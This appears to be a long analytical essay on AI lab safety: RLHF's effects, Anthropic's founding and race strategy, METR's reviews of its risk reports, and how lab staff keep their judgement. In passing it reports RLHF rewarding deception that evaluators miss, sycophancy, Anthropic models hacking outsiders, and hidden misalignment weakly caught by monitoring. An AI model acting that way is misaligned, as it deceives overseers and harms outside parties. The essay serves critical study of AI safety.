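Safety may not be a single quantity. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) ran eight safety benchmarks on up to 192 models and found that a single underlying score explained less than half of the differences between them, and that it took three scores to explain 77%. Models that were strict about refusing harmful requests also tended to refuse harmless ones, and strictness had almost no relation to truthfulness. The researchers didn't compare these scores with general capability, but their results suggest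 that "RLHF made models safer" could be true in one sense and false in another for the same model.

### What RLHF has done for safety

The clearest benefit is that models do more of what people ask and make up less. InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 on TruthfulQA. When a prompt asked for respectful language, it produced about 25% fewer toxic responses. Without such a request the advantage disappeared, and when the prompt asked for toxic language, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3. It had become better at following instructions, including harmful ones. Ouyang and colleagues called this perhaps the greatest limitation of their models and planned to use similar techniques to train models to refuse some requests, as labs have since done.

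RLHF also trains a model to produce whatever the labelers reward. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict this accurately. OpenAI's researchers suspected that telling labelers to favour humility had caused such answers. Labelers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so "human preferences" in practice meant an average over a few dozen contractors following OpenAI's instructions.

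RLHF's main limit in reducing catastrophic risk, as Christiano expected, is that the reward model learns from what people think of an answer, so a mistake or deception they don't notice can earn as high a score as honest work. Critics add that RLHF hides the symptoms of deeper problems and gives companies a false sense of security. Christiano replies that researchers can still train models without it when they want to study those problems, and that companies would otherwise have hidden them with cruder methods. His first point is true of researchers inside a lab, but it is less help to the public and governments, who mostly see models already trained with RLHF.

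RLHF may make models more sycophantic, since training on people's approval can reward flattery, but it can't be the whole explanation. Ren and colleagues found that sycophancy rose with capability almost as strongly in models without any chat training as in chat-trained models.

Labs have replaced parts of RLHF since 2022. Anthropic introduced a version in which people write a list of principles and an AI uses it to compare answers, so people make far fewer of the comparisons themselves. Direct preference optimisation, introduced in 2023, uses people's choices to adjust the language model without a separate reward model. For mathematics and programming, labs now rely heavily on reinforcement learning with automatic checks, such as whether a program passes its tests. Human preferences still matter for advice, tone and other things that no program can check. By 2026 RLHF in its original form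 is one part of a longer process, and the leading labs don't publish enough to show how large a part it is.

RLHF may also have sped up AI in a second way, which Habryka and Christiano didn't discuss in 2023. Labs learned how to apply reinforcement learning to large language models partly by doing RLHF, and that experience probably helped them when they turned to training models on mathematics and code with automatic checks. If so, an estimate of RLHF's effect based only on ChatGPT's popularity is too low.

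### Experiments and records that would help

OpenAI could test the claim about supervised training directly by training two copies of the model behind the first ChatGPT, one on good dialogues alone and the other with RLHF, spending the same amount on human labour for each. It could then offer both to ordinary users on the same free website and invite some of them to try to make the chatbots misbehave. If people came back to the supervised version nearly as often and it caused few scandals, Christiano was right about the product. OpenAI may already have part of the answer in its records of how customers used text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003.

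Finding out whether someone else would have developed RLHF would require looking at the plans of labs that employed none of the original group. It would support Christiano if a team at Google or Facebook with no link to OpenAI's alignment researchers had proposed, in 2021 or 2022, to train a chatbot on people's comparisons. If such teams began only after reading the InstructGPT paper or using ChatGPT, Habryka's larger estimates become more plausible.

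The safety value of RLHF research depends on whether the methods meant to follow it, such as debate and AI assistants, help people supervise an AI that knows more than they do. Researchers can test this with questions whose answers the experimenters know and the supervisors don't. If the methods help people reliably catch errors they would miss alone, and keep doing so as the AI gets stronger, RLHF was a first step towards supervising more capable AI. If the advantage fades as the AI improves, its main result was a better product.

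## Did founding Anthropic reduce the danger or add to the race?

When OpenAI released ChatGPT, Anthropic had kept a similar assistant from the public for more than half a year. Four years later, Anthropic makes some of the most capable models in the world, and its initial public offering in November 2026 raised more money than any before it. Its founders regard the early restraint and the later growth as parts of one strategy, while their critics think they abandoned that restraint in order to grow.

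### The split from OpenAI

Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI around the end of 2020 with several senior colleagues, including Jack Clark, who ran its policy work, and the researchers Chris Olah and Tom Brown. Four of Anthropic's founders had co-written the scaling laws paper, and Brown was first author of the GPT-3 paper.

Karen Hao reports in *Empire of AI* that Amodei and others complained to OpenAI board members about Sam Altman. They felt he had let them think they had a say over the Microsoft deal and the release of GPT-3 until it was too late to change either. Amodei then suggested to Jared Kaplan, and later to a wider group, that they could pursue safety better on their own. They were in a hurry because each generation of models would cost more to train than the last, and one of them told Hao, "we're on a clock." So they seem to have meant to build frontier models from the start.

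Hao thinks the founders also wanted more control over AI for themselves, though an Anthropic employee who joined in 2021 has called her an unreliable source on the company. The two motives are hard to separate, because anyone who distrusts their boss with a dangerous technology has a reason to want control of it.

The early money came largely from people who shared the founders' worries. Jaan Tallinn led the $124 million first round in May 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz took part. Tallinn has pointed out that Sam Bankman-Fried invested later, though critics often place him in that round. Bankman-Fried and his exchange FTX bought about $500 million of non-voting shares. Tallinn believes the founders didn't want venture capitalists' pursuit of profit to shape their early strategy.

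That protection didn't last. Amazon later invested $8 billion. In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei said he would seek money from Gulf states despite his misgivings, and admitted that the prospect of further investment could give such backers "soft power" over the company.

### What the strategy needs in order to work

The founders argued that safety researchers need to study the strongest models, and that a careful company at the frontier can set norms for its rivals and be heard by governments. Amodei calls this the "race to the top". In an October 2026 message reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he wrote that the approach is "hugely more effective" when the company using it is at the frontier.

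A simple calculation shows why the effect on rivals matters so much. Let *s* be the chance that Anthropic is the first to build a system that could cause a catastrophe. Let *a* be how much lower the risk is if Anthropic gets there first, *b* how much its research and example lower the risk at other labs, and *r* how much one more competitor raises the risk at every lab by leaving everyone less time. Then

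reduction in risk = *s* × *a* + (1 − *s*) × *b* − *r*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Anthropic has a one-in-three chance of being first, that its system would be five percentage points less risky than a rival's, and that its presence in the race adds two points of risk for everyone. If no other lab learns anything from it, the total risk rises by a third of a point. If its example makes the other labs' systems one point less risky, the total falls by a third of a point.

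Anthropic can therefore be the most careful lab and still have made the world more dangerous. Its influence on rivals can also be harmful (a negative *b*) if they copy its concessions.

### How careful the company has been

Anthropic's best-known example of restraint is its decision to hold back its first chatbot. In March 2023 the company wrote that it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and had decided to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began offering Claude to customers once the gap between Claude and publicly available models had narrowed. Amodei has since told the story many times, and most versions of it come from him. An Anthropic paper from April 2022 confirms that the company had an assistant trained with human feedback by then, but the only evidence of why it held the assistant back is its own account. Anthropic also had ordinary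 reasons to wait, since it was small and short of computing power.

If the account is true, Anthropic passed up a chance at the fame and money that went to OpenAI. The delay gave the world at most about seven more months, because OpenAI released its own chatbot at the end of November.

Amodei gave a newer example in October 2026. According to Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, he said that Anthropic had held back its model Mythos for four months and turned away companies under Chinese control. He also mentioned strong safeguards against biological weapons, a clash with the US Department of War, and a gift of 5% of the company's stock to a public benefit fund. Mowshowitz accepts that these decisions were expensive but thinks other legitimate considerations forced several of them.

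Anthropic also came first among the nine companies graded in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). Its grade was only a C+, as MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reported, and no company got an A in any category.

Some of Anthropic's own models have also hacked outsiders. The company wrote to Congress that this was best understood as the result of a faulty set-up, but later retreated from that letter. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) says it is partly luck that Anthropic has had no incident as bad as the attack on Hugging Face.

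Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, gives outsiders more to judge. Anthropic argued that its models probably have no strong hidden abilities and that severe hidden misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its makers didn't intend, is very unlikely. The company said its safeguards would be somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe even if such misalignment existed. According to a reader's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company had raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" and had discovered an eleven-month gap in its filters for chemical and biological misuse.

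The evaluation group METR examined the argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside.

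This is awkward for Anthropic because it works hard to remove the limits that METR found reassuring. If its models become much more capable, it will need better evidence about their goals and its own safeguards to reach the same conclusion.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their October review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions at its request.

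In May, METR (2026) had reached a similar verdict on an earlier report, agreeing that the danger from Anthropic's models automating research was very low but finding the company's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small survey of its staff and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only that report.

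METR received much more non-public information for its next assessment. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again accepts that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Others will find the evidence hard to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, because it might help other developers go faster.

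That is a respectable reason for secrecy, but a company that cared nothing for safety could give the same reason. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the field can't develop safety standards while it relies on judgements outsiders can't examine. The founders wanted frontier models partly to learn how dangerous such models were, and that knowledge helps the rest of the world much less if it stays inside the company.

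### Whether other labs followed

Anthropic's clearest influence on its rivals came in September 2023, when it published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a promise not to go beyond certain levels of capability until it had strong enough safeguards. Its policy staff promoted the idea to the American and British governments, and before the AI Safety Summit that autumn the leading companies were asked for similar policies. OpenAI and DeepMind soon published theirs. Anthropic was the first developer to adopt such a policy, but it can't take all the credit, because Paul Christiano, who had just become one of its trustees, had also been developing the idea and arguing for it.

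Christiano thought these policies meaningfully reduced risk, mainly by making a pause more likely if safeguards weren't ready in time. He also warned that voluntary promises were no substitute for regulation. Oliver Habryka objected to the name because it implies that a company can scale responsibly and should normally keep scaling.

Anthropic has weakened its promises. In 2023 it said it would define its fourth safety level before it had a model at the third. In May 2025 it put Claude Opus 4 at the third level without publishing a definition of the fourth, and a spokesperson said that a later revision had replaced the old commitment. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause.

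A company that stops alone may fall behind while doing little to reduce the overall risk. This is a serious argument, but it was just as true in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise. Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* warns of a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up AI development, which gives companies a reason to loosen them further. By July, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) was describing a retreat across the industry. Anthropic may not have caused that retreat, but a company that claims credit when others copy its safety policy should also accept some blame if they copy its withdrawals.

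The change also makes it harder for staff to hold the company to account. An employee had written down in advance what would make them quit, much as Richard Ngo recommends, including a severe or wilful violation of the scaling policy. Another LessWrong user asked what could still count as a violation if the company was likely to rewrite the policy whenever it became too burdensome.

Anthropic's record on legislation is also mixed. It opposed the first version of SB 1047, a Californian bill on catastrophic risks from AI, because the bill would have let the state penalise companies for inadequate precautions before any harm occurred. Anthropic wanted companies to be liable mainly after a disaster. After the legislature amended the bill, Amodei sent the governor a letter that the bill's supporters welcomed, but the governor vetoed the bill. Anthropic then backed SB 53, a narrower law that requires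 the largest developers to publish their safety plans. Amodei says the company argued for a stronger version at a time when supporting any AI regulation was politically risky.

In October 2026 someone leaked a draft federal bill that Anthropic had shown to a few congressional offices. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety campaigner, objected that it would override significant parts of state law and make it very hard for the federal government to block a dangerous system. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's head of federal affairs, who replied that the draft put proposals the company had already published into legal language and left out some things it would like passed. Mowshowitz doubted that the bill was better than no bill.

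Few other AI companies have supported laws like SB 53 so openly, and a legislator can point to Anthropic as proof that a leading lab can operate under them. Anthropic's reputation for safety also gives its support more weight than an ordinary company's. But if it backs a weak bill, other companies can cite that support as evidence that nothing stronger is needed.

### Whether it made the race faster

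In the March 2023 statement, Anthropic said it generally didn't publish work on capabilities because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". It also said it would be thoughtful about demonstrating new abilities. Moskovitz reportedly came away believing the company had an explicit policy of not advancing the frontier. Some employees later said that avoiding this had never been a commitment, only something the company was generally trying to do at the time.

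The written statement is closer to the employees' version, since it restricts publication and demonstrations but doesn't forbid building the world's best model. Even so, an early investor seems to have misunderstood the company's plans on a point that mattered a great deal to people worried about risk. If Anthropic's leaders knew this, they should have corrected him.

A month after the statement, an Anthropic pitch to investors leaked. It described a model ten times more capable than the strongest then available, which would require spending $1 billion over 18 months. Anthropic soon offered features its rivals lacked. In 2023 Claude could take in about 75,000 words at once, roughly three times as many as ChatGPT. In 2024 many programmers came to prefer Claude for large projects, and Anthropic released an early agent that could operate a computer.

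Remmelt Ellen, who had objected to the 80,000 Hours job board, concedes that none of these was a major advance on what others had. That defence no longer holds in 2026. Calvin's complaints include Anthropic's computing deals worth $500 billion, its team designing its own chips, and Claude's lead role in 26% of its AI development. On the day METR published its assessment, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing AI twice as quickly as a year earlier.

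Amodei replied to Calvin that such investments were ordinary business and came before his recent call for the industry to slow down. This is a better defense against a charge of hypocrisy than against a charge of accelerating AI development. His theory also implies that a company that has to stay at the frontier must match whatever its most reckless competitor spends.

Ellen calls Anthropic's founders "moderate accelerationists". In his view, they repeatedly chose to speed up AI, first by scaling GPT at OpenAI and then by starting a competitor, and gave poor safety reasons for doing so. He also criticises the company's lobbying and its work for the American military. He thinks the acceleration did so much harm that no later good deed could make up for it, and he dismisses the safety research as minor. He acknowledges that he argues only one side.

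The employee who joined in 2021 replied that many of his facts were wrong, that Anthropic had published important safety and interpretability research, and that commercial success could be part of a good safety strategy. They said they didn't have time for a detailed answer. Another commenter thought Ellen put far too much weight on speed and too little on who does frontier work, but accepted that Anthropic's leaders had made powerful AI arrive significantly sooner.

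Ellen makes a stronger case against the founders than against founding the company. Much of the acceleration he describes happened at OpenAI before Anthropic existed, and those models would have existed whether or not their makers left. By the time Anthropic sold its first product in 2023, ChatGPT had already alarmed Google, and Microsoft was spending billions, so Anthropic added less to the race by joining it than OpenAI did by starting it.

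Anthropic may still have added more to the race than an average competitor, because its models have been especially good at programming. AI companies can use that ability to build the next generation of AI, so progress in programming speeds up the field more than progress in, say, writing advertisements.

Anthropic may also have drawn people away from other work, since its reputation for care appeals to the idealistic engineers Ellen worried about. One commenter on Ellen's critique thought some roles listed by 80,000 Hours, such as one in alignment fine-tuning, could plausibly help only by making Anthropic more powerful. Nobody has published figures on how many of Anthropic's capabilities staff would otherwise have done safety research.

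### Going public

On 19 November 2026, Anthropic sold shares worth more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The day before, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that Dan Hendrycks directs, released *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories call Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accuse it of racing to build AI that improves itself while warning that such AI could escape human control. They also say it uses its safety branding to attract investors and employees.

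More than 1,000 people signed within a week. They included Geoffrey Irving, who had brought the case for scaling language models from OpenAI to DeepMind, and Nate Soares of MIRI. Max Tegmark also signed, though the Future of Life Institute, which he chairs, had ranked Anthropic first for safety four months earlier. These positions may be consistent, since a company can be safer than its competitors and still be unsafe.

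The range of signatories is less convincing as evidence. Guillaume Verdon founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, and Igor Babuschkin runs an AI company and co-founded another. They almost certainly don't want from Anthropic what Soares wants. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that Hendrycks said people in the coalition disagree on almost everything except the danger of a company that mistakes its own dominance for the greater good.

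The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) accompanied the statement. In Constantin's summary, it charges that Anthropic warns of self-improving AI but presents it to stock-market investors as one of its main advantages, abandoned its commitments to pause, and lobbied to weaken safety bills. Anthropic did abandon those commitments. The lobbying charge leaves out the laws Anthropic supported. The charge about self-improving AI identifies a real tension in the prospectus, and the warnings do little to resolve it. American law requires a company to tell investors about serious risks, so a warning in a prospectus costs it much less than delaying a product.

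Amodei had answered most of these criticisms a month earlier, in his reply to Calvin. He said the company had made mistakes, including in how it handled the draft bill and the letter to Congress, and took responsibility for them. He thought the sacrifices it had made for safety in the past year far outweighed Calvin's list.

Calvin and Amodei can both be right about their lists, because they expect different things from the company. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic looks good to someone who thinks AI's dangers are hard to address but that Anthropic's methods can address them, and that the outlook is grim for everyone if the dangers are much harder than that.

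In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Soares (writing as So8res, 2026) makes a criticism that applies whether or not Anthropic is better than its rivals. He is unsure whether expecting to build a technology more safely than others can justify building it when it threatens everyone. But he argues that anyone who builds it for that reason has an even greater duty to try to change the circumstances that seem to make it necessary.

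Amodei has done some of this. In September 2026 he repeated his call for slower development and committed Anthropic to independent evaluators, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026). Cotra notes that both Anthropic and OpenAI have reported slowing some of their reinforcement learning to improve safety. One LessWrong user thought that if Anthropic had really tried, it would have had about a 10% chance of reaching a meaningful agreement with OpenAI and Google, and suggested hiring professional negotiators to work on it full time. Another put the chance at 1 to 2% and cited antitrust law as an obstacle, but thought hiring negotiators was reasonable. Even a 1 to 2% chance would justify their salaries, since Anthropic is worth more than a trillion dollars.

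Selling shares to the public may make restraint harder. Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company and can choose a majority of its board. Critics point out that the trust chose directors such as Reed Hastings of Netflix, who is known for building a large business rather than for work on safety. *What could be more topical on the EAF* summarises a longer complaint that investors and competition influence Anthropic's decisions more than its formal safeguards do. A staff member replied that the trust has real legal control and was right to take its time over appointments. The trust has not yet publicly overruled the company's leaders on an important decision, so outsiders can't tell how much protection it gives.

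### If the founders had chosen differently

If the founders had stayed at OpenAI, the race would have had one fewer company, and the people who had scaled GPT-3 would have gone on improving OpenAI's models. OpenAI might have moved faster in 2021 and 2022, and perhaps more slowly after that for lack of a strong competitor. It would also have kept more senior staff who worried about the danger. Hao's account gives little reason to think Altman would have listened to them, since he had already overcome their objections to releasing GPT-3. Their best chance of stopping him would probably have come from the board, which dismissed him in November 2023, but employees and investors brought him back within days. Support for the board from a few more executives might have changed that result, though it isn't certain that the founders would have given it.

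The other possibility was a non-commercial institute. Anthropic's first $124 million would have paid for several models like GPT-3. But in April 2023 Anthropic told investors it would need to spend $1 billion over the next 18 months, about eight times as much. An institute funded by donations would have fallen behind the frontier within about two years.

An institute that built no frontier models could still have done a good deal of useful work. Researchers had made progress on interpretability with fairly small models, and METR tests frontier models without building them. An institute would also have had no product to sell when it advised governments, and no reason to oppose the stricter parts of a bill. But it would have depended on companies for access to their best models, as METR does, and it could not have shown by example that a leading company can delay a release or accept regulation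 and remain competitive.

The answer depends on how much safety research needs the newest models and how far rivals have followed Anthropic's example. In late 2023 there was good evidence that rivals were following, because Anthropic's main competitors had just published scaling policies of their own. That evidence is weaker now that Anthropic has dropped the most demanding part of its policy and the industry is retreating from its pledges. An institute with a few hundred million dollars therefore looks like a better alternative now than it probably did in 2021. But an institute could never have won the race, so someone who expects the winner's carefulness to decide how AI turns out can reasonably disagree.

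### Records that could decide it

Internal documents from OpenAI and Google could show how much Anthropic sped up the race. The most useful would be records of when managers decided to train or release a model, and why. The harm from an extra competitor was large if the two companies often chose earlier dates because of Claude, and small if they were mostly reacting to each other.

Safety staff at the same companies could say whether Anthropic's example helped them, for instance by describing a safeguard that managers refused to fund until Anthropic adopted it. It would also help to compare when companies weakened their policies after February 2026, and to learn whether anyone cited Anthropic's decision as a reason.

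The disputed assurances should be easier to check, because the documents Anthropic gave its first investors and employees would show whether it promised to stay behind the frontier or only let them think it would.

The most direct test of Anthropic's carefulness would be a decision that meant giving up its lead. Suppose METR or another evaluator concludes that a new Anthropic model has crossed a dangerous threshold, while OpenAI is about to release something just as strong. If Anthropic stops and loses customers as a result, that would be much better evidence of carefulness than another delay that did its business little harm. If it continues and changes the threshold, its critics will have good evidence that its safety policies weaken under competition.

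## Do safety-motivated staff keep their judgement and influence inside the labs?

Anthropic would be more likely to stop at a dangerous threshold if its own staff insisted on it, and many people worried about AI risk took jobs at the labs partly to be able to insist. This depends on two conditions that can fail separately. Staff have to recognise a bad decision after years of good pay and friendship with the people making it, and the company has to change course when they object.

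### Three ways for a lab to lose its critics

If a lab's staff complain about danger less than they used to, their values may have changed, their beliefs may have changed, or the people who complained may have left. These explanations are hard to tell apart from outside the lab, but they lead to different predictions.

Value drift changes what a person wants. A researcher who joined a lab to prevent a catastrophe may, after a few years, care more about building something impressive. This change should grow gradually with time in the job. It should also show outside work, such as in which charities the researcher supports, and it shouldn't reverse soon after they leave.

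*Motivated reasoning* means believing something because one's job or comfort depends on it. A researcher who reasons this way still wants to prevent a catastrophe but comes to think that the job helps. This can start as soon as they get a job offer, and it is likely to distort mainly the beliefs they need to justify staying. It is likely to weaken once they no longer need those beliefs, or when the evidence becomes too strong to explain away.

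Selection can lower the share of staff who are worried about AI risk without anyone changing their mind. Suppose a lab employs 50 people who are worried and 50 who aren't, and hires no one else. If 30% of the worried people and 10% of the others leave each year, about 17 worried people and 36 others remain after three years, and the worried share has fallen from 50% to 32%.

Drift and motivated reasoning threaten a recruit's own judgement. Selection does not, though it can ruin a lab's culture. People can also keep their judgement but stay silent because of a contract or fear for their careers, so silence is weak evidence of selection, drift or motivated reasoning.

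Experiments outside AI can rule out selection by assigning people to sides at random. In a series from the 1990s, Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues gave pairs of participants the same file from a lawsuit over a road accident, with one representing the plaintiff and the other the defendant. Each privately predicted what a judge would award, and earned more for an accurate prediction. The plaintiffs predicted larger awards than the defendants did. The gap shrank when participants learned which side they were on only after reading the file.

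The difference appeared within an hour, which is too soon for value drift to explain it. The participants seem to have read the evidence differently because they already had a side, even though they lost money when they were wrong. A researcher who studies a lab's safety plans after accepting a job there is in a similar position and has much more at stake.

### What researchers say about their own reasoning

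In *What just happened?*, Ngo looks back on his time at OpenAI and on Sam Altman's overhang argument for faster progress. He describes himself as "flinching away" from the possibility that he could no longer take Altman at his word. Altman's voice and body language made this possibility easier to avoid because they convey great sincerity, and Altman does enough out of real enthusiasm that people excuse the discrepancies. Ngo changed his mind only because of the plans for chip factories, which contradicted Altman more flatly than Ngo had been able to imagine.

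This looks like motivated reasoning, since Ngo's fear of AI hadn't gone away. He thinks the motivated reasoning began before he joined, when he was drawn to prestige and closeness to power, and that the company's social life made it worse. In his view, most alignment researchers at OpenAI became worse at handling such pressure, though he and Daniel Kokotajlo became better. He wrote this after leaving, and it suits his general thesis about the field. One commenter pointed out that Ngo's criticism has won him plenty of respect, so he may also be following his incentives.

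Yoshua Bengio, a late convert, makes a similar confession about a career spent mostly at a university. In an open letter of October 2026, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), he writes that he couldn't face the thought that his life's work might do harm. He played down his colleagues' warnings and told himself that any catastrophe was remote and that others would find a fix in time. ChatGPT made this too hard to keep up. He says he had believed what he needed to believe to go on with work he loved, so he wasn't only responding to new evidence when he changed his mind. If he is right, the work alone was enough to distort his judgement, without a frontier lab's salary.

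Leo Gao, who still works at OpenAI, doesn't think Ngo's history describes him. He told colleagues that browsing the web was a poor way to make models honest. He also remembers making another objection, and saying he had been right once OpenAI's heavy investment in faster chips came to light. He didn't work on WebGPT or ChatGPT, and instead studied what happens when a system is trained too hard on an imperfect measure of success. He no longer thinks this research helps much with alignment, but he is still confident that it didn't advance capabilities.

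Gao's account is also a recollection, though Ngo independently names him as one of the few people at OpenAI who now do better than Ngo did. If the account is accurate, working at OpenAI doesn't always destroy a person's judgement. But it didn't give Gao much influence, since OpenAI built WebGPT anyway and then turned it into ChatGPT.

### Which beliefs change

Anthropic's staff don't seem less worried about AI than people outside the labs, as they should be if they had protected their jobs by persuading themselves that it was safe. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at over 10%, and says the company has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Sam Marks wrote that more senior employees are more concerned. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) compares Hubinger's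 figure with a 2022 survey in which the typical machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly bad, or 10% when asked specifically about losing control of AI. The questions differ and the survey is old, but Hubinger's job hasn't obviously made him complacent.

Benton, whom Hubinger managed until late August 2026, writes that many of his former colleagues are terrified of the systems they are building. He says they feel they must either stop and let less careful people take over, or continue and risk taking part in enormous harm. Jacob Coxon, another researcher who left Anthropic, described a mood close to resignation, in which people accept the race and try to do their own part of it safely.

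An employee can therefore be honest about the danger and still reason badly about the job. To stay, they need only believe that leaving would achieve nothing or make things worse, not that AI is safe. That is much harder to check, and for many individuals it may be true. Motivated reasoning would also be most likely to distort this belief, since staying in the job depends on it. Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that fear within Anthropic of OpenAI and China sometimes felt excessive and could help people justify pushing ahead.

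Jan Kulveit, whose group in Prague held back its ideas for improving language models, thinks that when people follow money and status, their beliefs usually shift until the well-paid option looks harmless or even helpful. In his view, they rarely decide to do harm for a salary. He adds that intelligence doesn't protect people from this, because clever people come up with more sophisticated justifications.

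### From safety work to theory, start-ups and investing

Paul Christiano and Jacob Hilton are difficult cases for the view that labs capture the people they hire. Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center, a small group that works on the theory of alignment. Hilton, who had helped build WebGPT, later joined him. A commenter told Ngo that their moves would be surprising if researchers mainly wanted money and importance. Ngo replied that prestige draws people to the labs, where they do what their colleagues approve of, but that after a few years they have less to gain by staying.

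That reply makes his theory hard to refute, because it now fits both people who stay and people who leave. Their choice of work is good evidence that neither man's values had drifted far, but weaker evidence about their reasoning. Ngo regards Christiano's 2023 defence of human feedback as defensive, even though Christiano wrote it two years after leaving. People who have quit a job may still want to justify the work they did there.

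Christiano's public silence about OpenAI is also hard to interpret. Ngo couldn't find any criticism of the company by Christiano from his years there, and in September 2026 Christiano confirmed that he had signed its standard exit agreement, which barred him from disparaging it. He might have kept quiet because he agreed with OpenAI, because he thought quiet influence worked better, or because of the agreement.

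Others have moved in the opposite direction. In 2025 Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil left Epoch AI, a research group whose forecasts many people in AI safety rely on, and founded Mechanize. The company makes training environments and tests for AI agents, and its long-term aim is to automate all work. The founders said they were motivated by the enormous wealth that automation could create. They have also argued that full automation will come whether or not any particular person helps build it.

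Critics treated this as a betrayal, but Epoch's staff disagreed with one another about AI risk, and it isn't clear that the three were ever safety-motivated recruits. In 2023, Barnett argued publicly against an indefinite pause in AI development. If he had changed his mind, he did so well before Mechanize was founded, so the prospect of running the company can't easily explain the change.

Situational Awareness is an investment fund started by Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on OpenAI's team for aligning superintelligence. According to Ngo, it recently put $400 million into relieving a bottleneck in chip production. Carl Shulman, the fund's research director, worked at MIRI from 2010 to 2013 and co-wrote an early paper on how competing developers might trade safety for speed. Gao doesn't count the fund as part of AI safety, but it is hard to say that Shulman's career has been outside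 the field.

The investment may reflect value drift, since a fund exists to make money. The partners may also be following Jaan Tallinn's policy of investing in AI and spending the proceeds on safety, or they may believe that a lead in chips will let careful governments control the technology. How the partners spend their profits would help to distinguish these explanations, because someone whose values had drifted would have little reason to fund safety work.

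### OpenAI's critics from 2023 to 2026

Some insiders have changed how a lab behaves. A former member of DeepMind's communications and policy staff, commenting on Ngo's post, recalls that around 2018 the company coached researchers to call talk of existential risk unhelpful alarmism from science fiction. After staff lobbied for months, it became easier to acknowledge the risk in public, and the safety team could publish more. The resistance had come mainly from middle managers who didn't know that AGI might be near. The commenter still avoids saying more about DeepMind's distrust of other labs, because the habits from that training are too strong.

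OpenAI's board tried to use much greater power in November 2023, when it dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Futurism reports that the directors were also concerned about a lack of focus on safety. The board had the legal authority to dismiss him, but more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. Staff clearly can have enormous leverage when nearly all of them act together and a rival offers to hire them, but here they used it to restore the chief executive, and many of them had a lucrative share sale at stake.

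The following May, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike left OpenAI, and the company disbanded the Superalignment team they had led, which worked on controlling AI more intelligent than people. Leike said that safety had taken second place to "shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety*). John Schulman left in August, and Lilian Weng, who led work on safety systems, left in November (Obsolete, *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*). Rosie Campbell, another safety researcher, wrote when she resigned that the loss of so many people who had shaped the culture unsettled her.

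These departures are the best evidence for selection, but many of those who left stayed in the industry. Leike and Schulman went to Anthropic, and Schulman and Weng later joined Thinking Machines, another AI company. Worried researchers were moving between labs, which probably made Anthropic more cautious and OpenAI less so. Coxon, who worked at both, said that OpenAI's staff hadn't deeply absorbed what was at stake, while Anthropic's understood it but were stuck in a race.

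Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, tried a different form of pressure. When he left in 2024, he refused to sign an exit agreement that banned him from criticising the company, even though he risked losing his shares. After journalists made the agreements public, OpenAI said it would not enforce the ban. This succeeded in freeing other former employees to speak, but it didn't slow the company down. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" inside OpenAI on publishing research about the risks of AGI, and that the communications and lobbying staff had a growing say in what was fit to publish.

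In 2026 OpenAI moved its safety work into its research organisation. Mark Chen, who runs research, argued that this would involve safety staff in decisions about a model from the start, when previously they had mostly checked it at the end. According to The Next Web, critics replied that a safety team inside research has less independence and less power to delay a product. Both effects are likely. Early involvement helps most while a fault is still easy to fix, but safety staff need independence more when fixing it would mean missing a launch.

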